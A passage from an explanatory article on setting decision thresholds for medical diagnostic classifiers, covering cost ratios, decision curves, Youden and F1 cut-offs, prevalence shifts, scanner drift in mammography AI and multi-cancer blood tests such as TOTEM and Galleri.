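*EMMA-STRAT*, a classifier for four molecular subtypes of endometrial cancer, also comes with a range of thresholds for each subtype, such as 5% to 30% for the rarest. The researchers took each subtype's frequency into account when setting the ranges. This adjustment has no basis in the cost formula, because a calibrated probability already reflects how common a subtype is.

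### Net benefit and decision curves

Researchers can use the same costs to compare whole rules on a group of patients. Start from a policy of telling everyone "no disease". A rule that finds some of the ill saves Cm for each patient it finds and adds Cf for each false alarm. Dividing by Cm and by the number of patients, N, gives the net benefit:

net benefit = (patients found / N) − (false alarms / N) × t / (1 − t)

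The weight t/(1 − t) is Cf/Cm written in terms of the threshold. Net benefit is measured in ill patients found, so a net benefit of 0.05 is equivalent to finding five ill patients per 100 tested with no false alarms.

At the 10% threshold, ADNEX found 414 cancers and raised 164 false alarms among the 894 women, for a net benefit of 414/894 − (164/894)/9 = 0.44. The net benefit would have been 0.43 with advanced surgery for every woman and 0 with advanced surgery for none. The gain over operating on everyone looks small because nearly half of the women had cancer. Compared with that policy, ADNEX spared 296 women needless advanced surgery but missed 20 cancers. If nine false alarms offset one found cancer, sparing those 296 women is equivalent to finding about 33 cancers, which leaves a net gain of about 13 after subtracting the 20 missed.

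*Decision curve analysis* (Vickers and Elkin, 2006) introduced the decision curve, which plots net benefit against the threshold over a range of thresholds. The plot usually includes lines for treating everyone and treating no one. The threshold sets both the cut-off for acting and the weight on false alarms, so a reader should compare the curves at one chosen threshold, not across thresholds. Because many people misread the curves, *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) suggests labelling the horizontal axis "preference" and the vertical axis "benefit".

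As *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (2026) explains, a model beats treating no one when the share of flagged patients who have the disease is higher than the threshold. By the same algebra, it beats treating everyone when the share of unflagged patients who have the disease is lower than the threshold. The invented classifier gave a disease label to 45 of 50 ill people and 95 of 950 healthy ones, so 32% of the flagged people were ill, compared with 0.6% of the others. It therefore beats both alternatives at thresholds between 0.6% and 32%, which apply to anyone who considers a miss as bad as about 2 to 171 false alarms.

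With several diseases, the formula also has to deal with wrong labels. The three assumptions about Cw carry over. The same classifier named the correct disease for 40 people and the wrong one for 5. If a miss counts as nine false alarms, the net benefit per 1,000 people is:

| Assumption about a wrong disease | Calculation | Net benefit per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Costs nothing extra | 45 − 95/9 | 34.4 |
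| Costs as much as a miss | 40 − 95/9 | 29.4 |
| Costs a miss plus a false alarm | 40 − (95 + 5)/9 | 28.9 |

A clinic can calculate the net benefit of two rules on the same patients, using the same assumption for both, and keep the rule with the higher net benefit.

Most researchers draw a separate decision curve for each disease or group of diseases, so if the curves favor different models, no model is clearly best overall. Quintana and colleagues combine the curves into a single number. They divide each net benefit by prevalence so that a perfect model scores 1, average it over the thresholds clinicians might use, and then average across outcomes, weighted by clinical importance. In their main analysis, severe dehydration had about twice the weight of dehydration in general.

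The model for children under five reached 38% to 52% of the highest possible score, depending on the assumed thresholds, and the model for older patients reached 47% to 64%. Both beat the World Health Organization's guidelines whatever weight the severe outcome had. The method turns the problem into a set of yes-or-no questions, which is reasonable for degrees of dehydration but does not directly count the harm of treating one disease as another.

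The importance weights are necessary because a threshold doesn't measure how much is at stake. Benitez-Aurioles, Wynants and colleagues (2024), in *The continuous net benefit*, imagine two equal groups of patients, one with an optimal threshold of 10% and the other with 11%. In the first group neither diagnosis nor overdiagnosis matters much, and in the second both are matters of life and death. Giving the two net benefits equal weight would be a mistake, so the researchers multiply one by the relative value of the treatments before adding. If a lifestyle programme prevents half as many heart attacks as statins, its net benefit should count half as much.

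### Putting a number on a miss

Every formula so far depends on the ratio of Cm to Cf, and a clinic has no obvious way to get one. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning* argues that the gain from a correct decision to treat and the loss from a wrong one are unknown in most applications and impossible to measure.

Both costs can be measured in money, as Bench (2026) does in *From Confidence Scores to Decision Consequences* for a wearable device that looks for atrial fibrillation. A false alarm costs $690 for a confirmatory test and a physician's review. A miss costs the price of treating a stroke, $44,929, multiplied by the chance of having one within a year. If that chance is 2.5%, a miss costs $1,123 and the threshold is 690/(690 + 1,123) = 0.381. If the chance is 5.5%, the threshold falls to 0.218.

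Bench left out some costs that would change these thresholds. Its cost for a stroke covers treatment but not the damage to the patient's life. It also sets the cost of a correctly detected case at zero, although its own prices for tests, visits, anticoagulant drugs and treatment of bleeding add up to about $4,100 in the first year. That is more than a miss costs in any version of the model. Elkan warns that all costs must be measured from the same baseline, and that a correct label should never cost more than a mistake. With the $4,100 included, the cheapest policy would be never to detect the condition. Bench describes the cost model as a toy and cautions that a cost estimate can seem more objective than it is if readers don't see the assumptions behind it.

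Clinicians who cannot assign a cost to a stroke may still be able to say how many needless tests they would accept to find one case, and that number determines the threshold. According to Vickers, Cronin and colleagues (2008) in *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, a main advantage of decision curves is that they don't require the outside data on costs and preferences that traditional decision analysis usually needs.

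Clinicians can disagree about the threshold and still have reason to use ADNEX, which had a higher net benefit than operating on everyone or no one at every threshold from 5% to 40%. Barreñada and colleagues pooled 47 studies of ADNEX and estimated a 95% probability that the version with a blood marker would be useful at the 10% threshold in a new centre. Most of the validations had a high risk of bias, and the estimate fell to 89% when the researchers used only the better ones.

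Even when people agree that a model is useful, the surgeon still has to choose a threshold for each patient, ideally after asking that patient. Patients can also differ in how much they would gain from treatment. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues point out that statins work less well in some groups, so a missed case harms those patients less and their threshold should be higher.

The range of opinion is harder to handle with several diseases, because each disease needs its own range and the clinic also has to judge the cost of a wrong label. Quintana and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds and importance weights may be hard to determine and that choosing them could introduce considerable uncertainty.

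Every threshold implies a ratio between the harm of a miss and the harm of a false alarm, even if the clinic never chose one. Jones and colleagues, for example, gave patients with a narrowing five times the weight in training, which multiplies the program's reported odds of disease by about five. A reported probability of 0.5 therefore corresponds to real odds of about 1 to 5, or a probability of one in six. If t was near 0.5, as their error rates suggest, the threshold implied that a miss was roughly five times as bad as a false alarm. The five came from the number of simulated patients in each group, not from a judgement about harm. Elkan recommends training on the data as they are and weighing the harms of each error afterwards, so that anyone can see the weights.

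## Setting the threshold from patient data and keeping it valid

A clinic can calculate its threshold if it can say how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Many developers instead test a range of thresholds on patients whose diagnoses are already known and keep the one that does best by some measure. The choice of measure determines how many patients the classifier will miss, and the error rates hold only while new patients resemble those used to set the threshold.

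### Three thresholds for one model

*Identifying Mild Cognitive Impairment from Routinely Collected Physical, Functional and Psychosocial Measures* (Kodama, Ohnuma and colleagues, 2026) compared three thresholds on one model. The model screens people aged 65 or over at health check-ups in Akita, Japan, for mild cognitive impairment, a stage between normal ageing and dementia, to choose who should have a 20-minute cognitive assessment. It uses 34 routine measurements and no memory tests. Walking speed, age and years of education matter most.

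The model is a random forest, which averages the outputs of many decision trees. The researchers trained it on 1,855 people and tested it on another 795, of whom 227 had the impairment. The area under its ROC curve was 0.72. Because there is only one disease to detect, the default-class rule is a single cut-off.

| Threshold | Cases found | Cases missed | People referred | Referred without the impairment | Youden index | F1 score |
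|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61 | 166 | 92 | 31 | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| 0.321 | 137 | 90 | 308 | 171 | 0.30 | 0.51 |
| 0.169 | 203 | 24 | 600 | 397 | 0.20 | 0.49 |

The usual default threshold is 0.5. It misses nearly three quarters of the cases, and its accuracy is 75%, compared with 71% for telling everyone they are well.

Kodama and colleagues set a target sensitivity, choosing the threshold of 0.169 to find at least 90% of the cases in the training data. A developer can instead set a target specificity, as the makers of the cancer blood test in the next section did. This limits the false-alarm rate, and the healthy people needed to measure it are usually easy to recruit in large numbers.

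The threshold of 0.321 had the highest Youden index (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) in the training data. *One Curve, Different Weights* (2026) interprets the index as the extra share of ill people that a threshold flags, compared with flagging people at random at the same false-alarm rate.

The F1 score is another common measure:

F1 = 2 × cases found / (all cases + all people flagged)

This score leaves out the healthy people whom the classifier correctly clears. In this study it is almost the same whether 308 people are referred or 600. Flagging all 795 would score 0.44, a better result than using the threshold of 0.5.

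The counts are more informative. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.321 finds 76 more cases and adds 140 needless assessments, or 1.8 per additional case. Lowering it further to 0.169 finds another 66 cases and adds 226 needless assessments, or 3.4 per additional case. A town that would accept five needless assessments to find one case should therefore prefer 0.169, if it has the staff.

Most of the towns can pay for only roughly 300 to 350 assessments in each cycle of check-ups, so only the 0.321 threshold fits their capacity. Kodama and colleagues consider its 40% miss rate acceptable only if the town repeats the check-up every year. They advise towns with less capacity not to use the model at all, but their results suggest it would still help those towns. At a threshold of 0.5, a town would find 61 cases in 92 assessments, whereas 92 people picked at random would include about 26.

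### The cost ratio inside the Youden index

The Youden index seems to need no judgement about costs, because it adds up two rates and gives them equal weight. On calibrated probabilities, however, it always leads to the same threshold. Suppose a clinic considers flagging one more patient, whose probability of disease is p. On average this raises sensitivity in proportion to p / prevalence, and it raises the false-alarm rate in proportion to (1 − p) / (1 − prevalence). The index goes up when:

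p / prevalence ≥ (1 − p) / (1 − prevalence)

p × (1 − prevalence) ≥ prevalence × (1 − p)

p ≥ prevalence

The best threshold by this measure is therefore the prevalence. Equivalently, *Parametric ROC Analysis and Optimal Cutoff Selection* (2026) shows that for raw test scores the index peaks where a score is equally common among ill and healthy people. Such a score is no evidence for or against illness, so the patient's probability of illness stays at the prevalence.

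Under the cost formula, using the Youden threshold amounts to counting one miss as h false alarms, where h is the ratio of healthy to ill people in the sample. This ratio is 19 at a prevalence of 5% and 1 at 50%. *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio* (Smits, 2010) illustrates this with two invented groups of 120 people. The test has the same sensitivity and specificity in both, but 25% of one group are ill and 75% of the other. The Youden index picks the same cut-off for both, which amounts to counting a miss as three false alarms in the first group and as a third of a false alarm in the second. A doctor who thinks the two errors equally bad should use different cut-offs in the two groups.

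Smits finds it hard to imagine an oncologist who weighs a missed lung cancer differently in men and women because the disease is more common in men. He objects to using the index by default, but sees a use for it in some screening programmes. Where disease is rare and a positive result only leads to a visit to the doctor, weighting misses heavily may be about right.

In the Japanese study, the random forest was well calibrated and the prevalence was 28.6%, so in theory the Youden threshold should be about 0.286, which weights a miss as heavily as 2.5 false alarms. The estimates were 0.321 from the training data and 0.241 from the test data, on either side of the predicted value. The gap between them shows how imprecise an estimate from a few hundred cases is.

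That gap matters if a developer picks the threshold on the same patients used to report the results, as Kodama and colleagues did in the first version of their paper, which they later corrected. The threshold taken from the test data appears to find 82% of cases instead of 60%. Most of that gain comes from the lower threshold, since specificity falls from 70% to 51%. The overstatement of performance is the rise in the Youden index from 0.30 to 0.33.

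The F1 score also implies a cost ratio. Flagging one more patient, whose probability of disease is p, adds 2p on average to the numerator of F1 and 1 to the denominator. This raises the score if 2p is greater than the current F1, so the best threshold is half of the highest F1 the classifier can reach. In the Japanese study the highest F1 is at least 0.54, which puts the threshold near 0.27. F1 cannot exceed 1, so this threshold cannot exceed 0.5. A worse classifier has a lower F1 and therefore a lower threshold, so a missed patient counts for more relative to a false alarm simply because the classifier is worse.

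### More than two classes

Separating three ordered classes, such as healthy, mild and severe, with a single score requires two cut-offs. As *The underlap coefficient as a measure of a biomarker's discriminatory ability* (2025) explains, the three-class Youden index adds up the share of each class that the cut-offs classify correctly. It runs from 1, when the three classes have identical score distributions, to 3, when the scores separate them perfectly.

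The middle class tends to be classified less accurately than the other two, because its patients can be mistaken for either neighbouring class. *Stable Sparse Classifiers Identify qEEG Signatures that Predict Learning Disabilities (NOS) Severity* applied the index to a score from brain-wave recordings of 85 people, in three groups that differed in the severity of their learning disabilities. The best cut-offs, 3.01 and 3.42, correctly classified 77% of the lowest group and 79% of the highest, but only 41% of the middle group.

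Narrowings in different arteries have no order, so two cut-offs on one score cannot tell them apart. A developer could still choose the rule that maximises the sum, across classes, of the share of patients labelled correctly. Giving a patient label k adds to this sum, on average, an amount proportional to the patient's probability of k divided by the share of people in class k. The rule therefore picks the label for which this ratio is highest.

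If the invented artery patient from the first section comes from a population where 5% are ill and the three arteries are affected equally often, the probability of a narrowed aorta is about 3.3%, twice its usual 1.7%, while the probability of "no disease" is 94%, just below its usual 95%. The rule would choose "aorta", as the ratio rule would if a miss counted as 57 false alarms. Again, the 57 comes only from the prevalence. *Robust posterior inference for Youden's index cutoff* (2021) puts an adjustable weight on each kind of error for ordered classes, so a clinic can again decide how much each error matters.

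### Bands instead of one cut-off

Any single cut-off puts some patients with almost the same score into different classes. *Cut‐points and gray zones* discusses this problem for Alzheimer's blood tests, where people with and without the disease have overlapping results and those in the overlap may need a confirmatory test.

A test can instead report a band. Buturović, Mayhew and colleagues (2024), in *Development of Machine Learning Classifiers for Blood-based Diagnosis and Prognosis*, describe a test for emergency patients who may have an infection or sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It measures the activity of 29 genes in the blood, and two classifiers use the measurements to estimate the likelihood of a bacterial infection, of a viral infection, and of severe illness. Four thresholds divide each likelihood into five bands, from very low to very high. The doctor combines the three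 results, because the test names no disease and has no default label.

The developers judge each band by its likelihood ratio, which is the share of patients with the condition whose results fall in the band divided by the same share among patients without it. A doctor can multiply a patient's odds of disease before the test by this ratio to get the odds after it. If 20% of similar patients have a bacterial infection, the odds before the test are 0.25. A result in a band with a ratio of 0.1 lowers them to 0.025, a probability of 2.4%.

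With twelve thresholds to set, the developers used a genetic algorithm. It starts with random sets of four thresholds, scores each set by how close it comes to targets such as the desired likelihood ratios of the lowest and highest bands, and then repeatedly combines and alters the best sets. Experts then adjusted the resulting thresholds by hand, using clinical judgement.

Buturović and colleagues consider the choice of patients for tuning the thresholds an unsolved problem. Tuning on the same patients used to measure performance inflates the estimate, and setting patients aside wastes scarce data. As a compromise, they tune the thresholds both ways and compare the results. If holding patients out makes no clinically important difference, they tune on everyone.

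### How many cases a threshold needs

Suppose a developer sets the threshold at the lowest score among n ill patients who were not used in training. The classifier misses none of these patients, but it will miss some future ones.

To see how many, consider the score that 5% of all ill patients fall below. The threshold will miss more than 5% of future patients only if it lies above that score, and that happens only if all n patients in the sample scored above it. Each of them does so with probability 0.95, so for n independent patients the probability is 0.95ⁿ. The developer wants this to be 5% or less:

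0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ log(0.05) / log(0.95) = 58.4

If a threshold misses 5% of ill patients, the probability that it misses none in a sample of 59 is 4.9%, and in a sample of 58 it is 5.1%. A threshold that misses none of 59 ill patients therefore supports the claim of "at most 5% missed" with 95% confidence, and a smaller sample cannot. A limit of 1% needs 299 cases. At a prevalence of 5%, finding 59 cases means testing about 1,180 people. If the claim has to hold for each disease separately, each needs 59 cases.

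A larger sample allows a higher threshold, because the developer can afford to miss a few of its patients. The number of misses in the sample follows a binomial distribution, which gives these minimum sizes for the same guarantee:

| Misses allowed in the sample | Cases needed | Share of the sample missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 0% |
| 1 | 93 | 1.1% |
| 2 | 124 | 1.6% |
| 5 | 208 | 2.4% |

If a developer picks the threshold that misses 5% of cases in the sample, the miss rate in the population will exceed 5% about half the time. In the Japanese study, the threshold chosen to detect at least 90% of the training cases detected 89.4% of the test cases. The shortfall was small because the training data held 530 cases.

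### Capping the worst error

Neyman-Pearson classification uses this guarantee to build a whole classification rule. The developer caps the rate of the more serious error, usually missed cases, and chooses the rule with the fewest other errors among those that stay within the cap. The clinic sets this limit instead of deciding how much worse one error is than another, which may be easier when there are many kinds of error.

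Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Hierarchical Neyman-Pearson Classification for Prioritizing Severe Disease Categories in COVID-19 Patient Data*, extended the method to several classes. They combined 20 datasets of gene activity in blood cells from 864 people, of whom 318 had severe COVID-19, 353 had mild or moderate disease and 193 were healthy. Their rule works down from the most severe class:

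1. If the probability of "severe" is at least t1, the label is "severe".
2. Otherwise, if the probability of "moderate" divided by that of "healthy" is at least t2, the label is "moderate".
3. Otherwise, the label is "healthy".

This is a default-class rule with a separate test for each disease class, and step 2 is the ratio rule. The researchers cap how often severe patients get a milder label and how often moderate patients get the label "healthy".

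A moderate patient whom step 1 has already labelled "severe" can no longer be sent home as healthy, so t2 can be higher than if it were set on its own. Ignoring this still keeps errors under the cap but mislabels more healthy people. In simulations with a 5% cap and logistic regression, it mislabelled 8.2% of them as moderate, compared with 4.6% when t2 allowed for step 1. The simulations also confirm that aiming for exactly 5% is risky. When the researchers read t1 off a ROC curve, the error rate for severe patients averaged about 5%, but it was above 7.4% in one run in twenty. With their own method, it was above 4.5% in one run in twenty.

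In the COVID-19 data, ordinary classifiers gave more than 20% of severe patients a milder label on average, and in many cases more than 40%. Wang and colleagues capped both this error and the labeling of moderate patients as healthy at 20%, with a 20% chance of exceeding each cap. Across 50 random splits of the data, the method achieved this with every classifier they tried, and overall error rose only slightly. Ordinary classifiers had labeled only about 10% of moderate patients healthy, so the method could often raise t2 and give fewer healthy people a false alarm. A clinic would probably want tighter caps, since these still allow one severe patient in five to get a milder label.

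Class-conditional conformal prediction also sets a threshold for each class from held-out patients, but returns a set of labels. For the label "aorta", the developer uses the lowest aorta probability among n held-out patients who have a narrowed aorta as the threshold. A new patient's set contains every label whose probability reaches that label's threshold.

The guarantee holds because, if a new aorta patient is like the n held-out ones, each of the n + 1 patients is equally likely to have the lowest score. The new patient therefore scores below the threshold, which is the lowest held-out score, with probability at most 1/(n + 1). With 19 held-out patients, that is 5%. This takes far fewer patients than the 59 needed for 95% confidence that the miss rate is at most 5%, because the 5% here is an average over all the samples the developer might have drawn. For any one sample of 19, the chance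 that the true miss rate is above 5% is 0.95¹⁹, or 38%.

A clinic could combine this with a default-class rule by sending a patient home only if "no disease" is the only label in the set. On average, at most 5% of patients with each disease would be sent home. Patients with several labels in their set would need another test, which makes the method a form of reject option. Wang and colleagues note that it resembles their own method, which always gives one label and controls the errors with high probability.

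### When the prevalence changes

The first section lowered the invented artery patient's probability of disease from 55% to about 6% for a population with fewer ill people. The correction follows from the odds of disease for a given set of measurements:

odds of disease = prevalence odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more common those measurements are among ill people than among healthy ones. If illness looks the same in both populations, only the prevalence odds change, so:

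new odds = old odds × (new prevalence odds / old prevalence odds)

In the artery example, the prevalence fell from 50% to 5%, which divides the odds by 19 and turns a probability of 0.5 into 0.05. The whole scale shifts:

| Probability on half-ill data | Probability where 5% are ill |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 0.68 | 0.10 |
| 0.90 | 0.32 |
| 0.95 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 | 0.84 |

A clinic that wants to act at a 10% risk can either correct every probability or move the cut-off for the uncorrected probabilities to 0.68. If it keeps its old cut-off, sensitivity and specificity stay the same, but the cut-off implies a different cost ratio.

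With several diseases, the clinic multiplies each label's probability by that label's new share of the population divided by its old share, then rescales the results to add up to one. This can change which disease is most probable. The invented artery patient had a probability of 0.30 for the aorta and 0.15 for the first iliac. If the first iliac is affected three times as often as the aorta in the new population, it becomes the more probable of the two.

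Class weights, such as the fivefold weight that Jones and colleagues gave patients with a narrowing, distort probabilities in the same way. Suppose that, of the patients with a particular set of measurements, a share p are ill, and each ill patient counts w times. The program then learns the weighted share:

reported probability = w × p / (w × p + 1 − p)

Weighting the ill class by w during training multiplies the reported odds of illness by w. If 5% of patients are ill, a weight of 19 has the same effect as training on data in which half the patients are ill, and a true probability of 0.05 is reported as 0.5. Dividing the reported odds by w recovers the true odds. With several classes, each class's probability must be divided by that class's weight, and the results rescaled to sum to 1.

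This holds for methods whose predicted probabilities closely fit the weighted data, such as logistic regression. Other methods may respond less. In the Japanese study, balancing the classes required a weight of about 2.5, which should have moved the Youden threshold from 0.321 to about 0.54, but the weighted random forest's threshold was only 0.330. This is possibly because deep decision trees end in groups of patients who nearly all have the same diagnosis, so weighting barely changes the proportions within each group. A developer should therefore check calibration after weighting instead of relying on the formula alone.

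### New scanners and new sites

The prevalence correction fails if the measurements change. Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, describe a common cause: a hospital replaces a scanner or updates its image-processing software. The classifier may still rank patients as well as before, with the same area under the ROC curve, while its sensitivity and specificity at a fixed threshold drift. They proposed an automatic recalibration that aligns the classifier's outputs on new images with those from before the change, without needing confirmed diagnoses. Any method that matches outputs this way assumes a similar mix of patients before and after the change. If disease has become more common, the method will remove that real increase too.

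Two studies from 2026 show how large the drift can be in breast screening. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) ran a commercial program on 22,673 mammograms taken on three makes of machine in a Swiss screening programme. The program gives each mammogram a score of up to 100. Across all the machines, a threshold of 23 had the highest Youden index, and the researchers then found the best threshold for each machine.

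| Machine | Sensitivity / specificity at 23 | Machine's own threshold | Sensitivity / specificity at own threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens | 90.5% / 76.9% | 37 | 87.8% / 87.6% |
| GE | 90.5% / 77.6% | 30 | 90.5% / 83.1% |
| Philips | 65.7% / 95.4% | 16 | 77.1% / 92.0% |

The median score was 3 on the Philips machines, compared with 10 on Siemens and 8 on GE. According to an executive at the company, the training images came mostly from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines. Separate thresholds reduced the share of women the program flagged from 18.6% to 12.7%, and the program found two more cancers. The thresholds could not correct the ranking on the Philips machines. Radiologists reading without the program had found 94% of the cancers on those machines. Blum and colleagues suggest that some machines may have to go without the program.

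The separate thresholds are uncertain because the researchers chose and evaluated them on the same women, and only 35 of the 130 cancers were imaged on Philips machines and 21 on GE. The 95% confidence interval for the Philips sensitivity runs from 60% to 90%. The overall Youden threshold also implies that missing one cancer is as bad as about 173 false alarms, because so few of the women had cancer.

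*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem with Google's mammography program in Britain's National Health Service. The researchers set the program's threshold on mammograms from 2016 and ran it in 2023 at 12 London sites in two screening services, without affecting patients' care. The program recalled 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human reader recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. The researchers raised the threshold after about two weeks, and the program's recall rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. The area under the ROC curve was 0.98 on both the old and new data.

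In the older data, the program had already recalled 10.9% of women on images from a newer Hologic machine, compared with 6.3% on the older model. Kelly and colleagues reset the threshold mainly from recall rates, which are available within days. Cancers build up too slowly for a quick check of sensitivity. The whole deployment found 73, with 23 at one service and 50 at the other. Recall rates also varied a lot from week to week, which makes a gradual drift hard to spot.

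Differences in thresholds could also explain why trials of such programs disagree. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* compares six studies in which the recall rate fell by about a fifth in Denmark and rose by 13% in Spain. The review attributes the difference to where each programme set its threshold and how it settled disagreements between readers, rather than to the algorithm.

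### When nobody knows the prevalence

In an epidemic the prevalence may be unknown and changing by the week. Patrone and Kearsley (2020), in *Classification Under Uncertainty*, worked on this problem at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), using antibody tests for COVID-19. If the prevalence is known and both errors are equally bad, the rule with the fewest errors is to call a sample positive when:

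prevalence × P(measurement if positive) > (1 − prevalence) × P(measurement if negative)

Many laboratories instead call a sample positive if its value is more than three standard deviations above the mean of the negative samples. This rule ignores the prevalence and what positive samples look like. On 401 samples with known status, the prevalence-based rule found 50 of the 58 positives and the original method found 45.

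If the prevalence is unknown, one answer is to estimate it. Suppose a test flags 90% of ill people and 10% of healthy ones, as the invented classifier in the first section did, and it flags 14% of a new population. Some of those are false alarms, and the share of ill people follows from:

prevalence = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

The estimated prevalence is (0.14 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10), or 5%, whereas counting positive labels would have given 14%. The laboratory then uses the estimate to set the cut-off, without having to decide which individuals are ill.

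The precision of the estimate depends on how well the test separates ill people from healthy ones. With 1,000 people, the standard error in this example is about 1.4 percentage points. For the artery program under the default-class rule, which flags 83.2% of ill people and 50.4% of healthy ones, it would be about 4.8 points. That is too imprecise to distinguish a prevalence of 5% from one of 1% or 10%.

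Luke, Kearsley and Patrone (2022), in *Optimal classification and generalized prevalence estimates for diagnostic settings*, extended the method to several classes. They divide the possible measurements into as many regions as there are classes, use training data to estimate the share of each class that falls in each region, and then find the new population's total in each region. Solving the resulting equations gives the size of each class. They tested the method on people who had been infected with COVID-19, vaccinated, or neither. For one vaccine, it estimated the shares at 30.0%, 17.7% and 52.3%, against true figures of 28.6%, 19.3% and 52.1%. Using the estimated shares to label people gave an error rate of about 5%.

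The other approach is to leave some samples unclassified. In Patrone and Kearsley's method, the laboratory gives only a range for the prevalence. A sample is classified as positive if it would be positive even at the lowest prevalence in the range, and negative if it would be negative even at the highest. The rest are tested further. For a range of 1% to 90%, a positive sample must have a likelihood ratio above 99 and a negative one a ratio below 1/9. The region in between was small for the antibody test even with this wide range, because most positive and negative samples were far apart.

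Patrone, Binder and colleagues (2023), in *Analysis of Diagnostics (Part I)*, use the same dependence to measure confidence in two-class tests. As the assumed prevalence rises, a sample's label changes only once, from negative to positive. If it changes at a prevalence of 20%, the sample's likelihood ratio is 4. Where 5% of people are ill, that patient's probability of disease is 17%.

A laboratory may also want to know the highest error rate a test could have at any prevalence. In *Inequalities for Optimization of Classification Algorithms* (2025), Patrone and Kearsley point out that many antibody tests from 2020, when few people had been infected, changed in accuracy as infections spread. The overall error rate is the average of the class error rates, weighted by prevalence, so it can never exceed the highest of them. Patrone and Kearsley also expect a useful test to classify more than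 half of every class correctly. At its published threshold, the artery program falls just short of this for healthy people, classifying 49.6% of them correctly.

All of the NIST methods assume that the measurements in each class keep the same distribution, so they can fail on a new machine. If the Swiss programme had measured its error rates only on Siemens machines, it would have found that the program flagged 90.5% of women with cancer and 23.1% of the others at a threshold of 23. On the Philips machines, the program flagged 5.0% of women, so the formula would have given a cancer prevalence of −27%. The programme could at least have told from that impossible figure that something other than prevalence had changed, but a smaller shift would produce a believable figure that was wrong.

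## A cancer blood test that reports "no signal" by default

A developer who can't quantify the harm of a missed case can still decide in advance how many false alarms to allow, as the makers of multi-cancer blood tests do. These tests look for DNA fragments that tumours shed into the blood. They are meant for people with no symptoms, of whom 98 or 99 in 100 will not be diagnosed with cancer in the following year. The tests report "no signal" unless a person's score is higher than that of nearly all healthy people. The best-known test is Galleri, from the American company GRAIL, which has run a randomised trial of it on about 142,000 people.

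Galleri and several competing tests measure methylation, the pattern of chemical tags on DNA. The pattern differs between tumours and normal tissue, and between organs, so one blood sample can show both that a person may have cancer and where it may be.

### One score for cancer, then another for the organ

These tests split the diagnosis into two steps. A first classifier computes a single score for cancer of any kind. If the score is below the cut-off, the result is "no signal" and the program stops. If it is above the cut-off, a second classifier predicts the organ.

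The default-class rule in the artery study decided in one step whether a person had a disease and which one, so it could miss someone whose risk was spread over several diseases. A two-step test avoids this by first judging all cancers together, much like the total-probability rule, but the organ it then names can be unreliable. Suppose a blood sample gives a 6% probability for each of seven cancers, and that nobody has two. The total is 42%, so a test with a 10% cut-off on the total would report a signal. If the person did have cancer, though, the organ it named would be right only one time in seven, so the doctor would have to be ready to look elsewhere.

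A default-class rule also produces more false alarms with each disease added, unless t goes up. Fifty separate cancer tests, each with a false-alarm rate of 0.4% and independent errors, would give 18% of healthy people at least one false alarm. A single first score has one false-alarm rate, however many cancers it covers. *Analytical validation of a multi-cancer early detection test with cancer signal origin* (Alexander, Lin and colleagues, 2023) gives the buildup of false alarms as a reason for not screening with a series of single-cancer tests.

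### How TOTEM sets its cut-off

Xiong, Han and colleagues (2024), in *TOTEM*, describe a two-step test in enough detail to follow it from the blood sample to the answer. They collected blood from 500 healthy people and 733 patients with cancer of the breast, bowel, oesophagus, stomach, liver, lung or pancreas, and used 70% of the samples for training. The first step uses 57 regions of DNA:

1. For each region, the program measures the share of DNA fragments that are fully methylated and calculates how far this is from the average in healthy training samples, in standard deviations.
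2. It converts each distance into a p-value, the probability of so extreme a result in a healthy person.
3. It combines the 57 p-values into one score, with more weight on regions where it read more DNA. A high score means the blood looks unlike that of healthy people.
4. If the score is above 4.451, the program reports a signal, and a second model picks an organ from the seven.

The threshold of 4.451 is the 98th percentile of the scores of the 350 healthy people in the training set, so only seven of them scored higher. It does not take into account prevalence or the harm of a missed cancer. Xiong and colleagues capped the false alarms and accepted the resulting sensitivity, whereas Wang and colleagues, using COVID-19 data, capped the misses and then minimized the false alarms.

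On the test set, the program reported "no signal" for all 150 healthy people, a specificity of 100%. It found 148 of the 220 cancers, or 67.3%, but only 45.7% of those at stages I and II. The confidence interval for specificity is 97.6% to 100%, so among 99,000 healthy people the test could produce between zero and about 2,400 false positives. In a second group, in which the only cancers were liver and stomach, specificity was 98.6% and sensitivity 55.9%.

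Xiong and colleagues trained the organ model only on patients whose cancer the first step had detected. It picked the right organ for 115 of the 148 detected cancers in the test set. Of all 220 patients, 52% got the right organ, 15% got the wrong one and 33% got "no signal". The organ model has no "no disease" label, so it can't correct a false alarm from the first step. It would name one of its seven organs for a healthy person, or for someone with cancer in another organ, such as the kidney.

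### What GRAIL has published about Galleri

Alexander and colleagues, who worked at GRAIL, describe an earlier version of Galleri. That version reads more than 100,000 regions of DNA and combines logistic regressions to compute a score. The cut-off is the 99.4th percentile of scores in the training samples from people without cancer. *Opportunities for Early Cancer Detection* reports 1,521 such samples, so about nine would score above the cut-off.

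GRAIL also converts the score into a percentile. A score of 99.4 means the sample looks more like cancer than 99.4% of the samples from people without cancer. The person's chance of having cancer depends on the prevalence and is far lower than 99.4%.

*Transforming the landscape of early cancer detection using blood tests* (Liu, 2021) reports that this version had a specificity of 99.3% and a sensitivity of 54.9% on samples held out from training. Sensitivity rose from 18% at stage I to 93% at stage IV. The second step named an organ for 96% of the samples with a cancer-like signal, and 93% of those answers were correct, so about 89% of signals came with the right organ.

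Scores near the cut-off can fall on either side of it by chance. When Alexander and colleagues tested pairs of samples from the same people with cancer, the two results agreed in 31 of 34 pairs.

GRAIL has since changed the test. The version in its recent trials reported one or two likely organs, and the version now on sale reports one.

### Why the cut-off is so high

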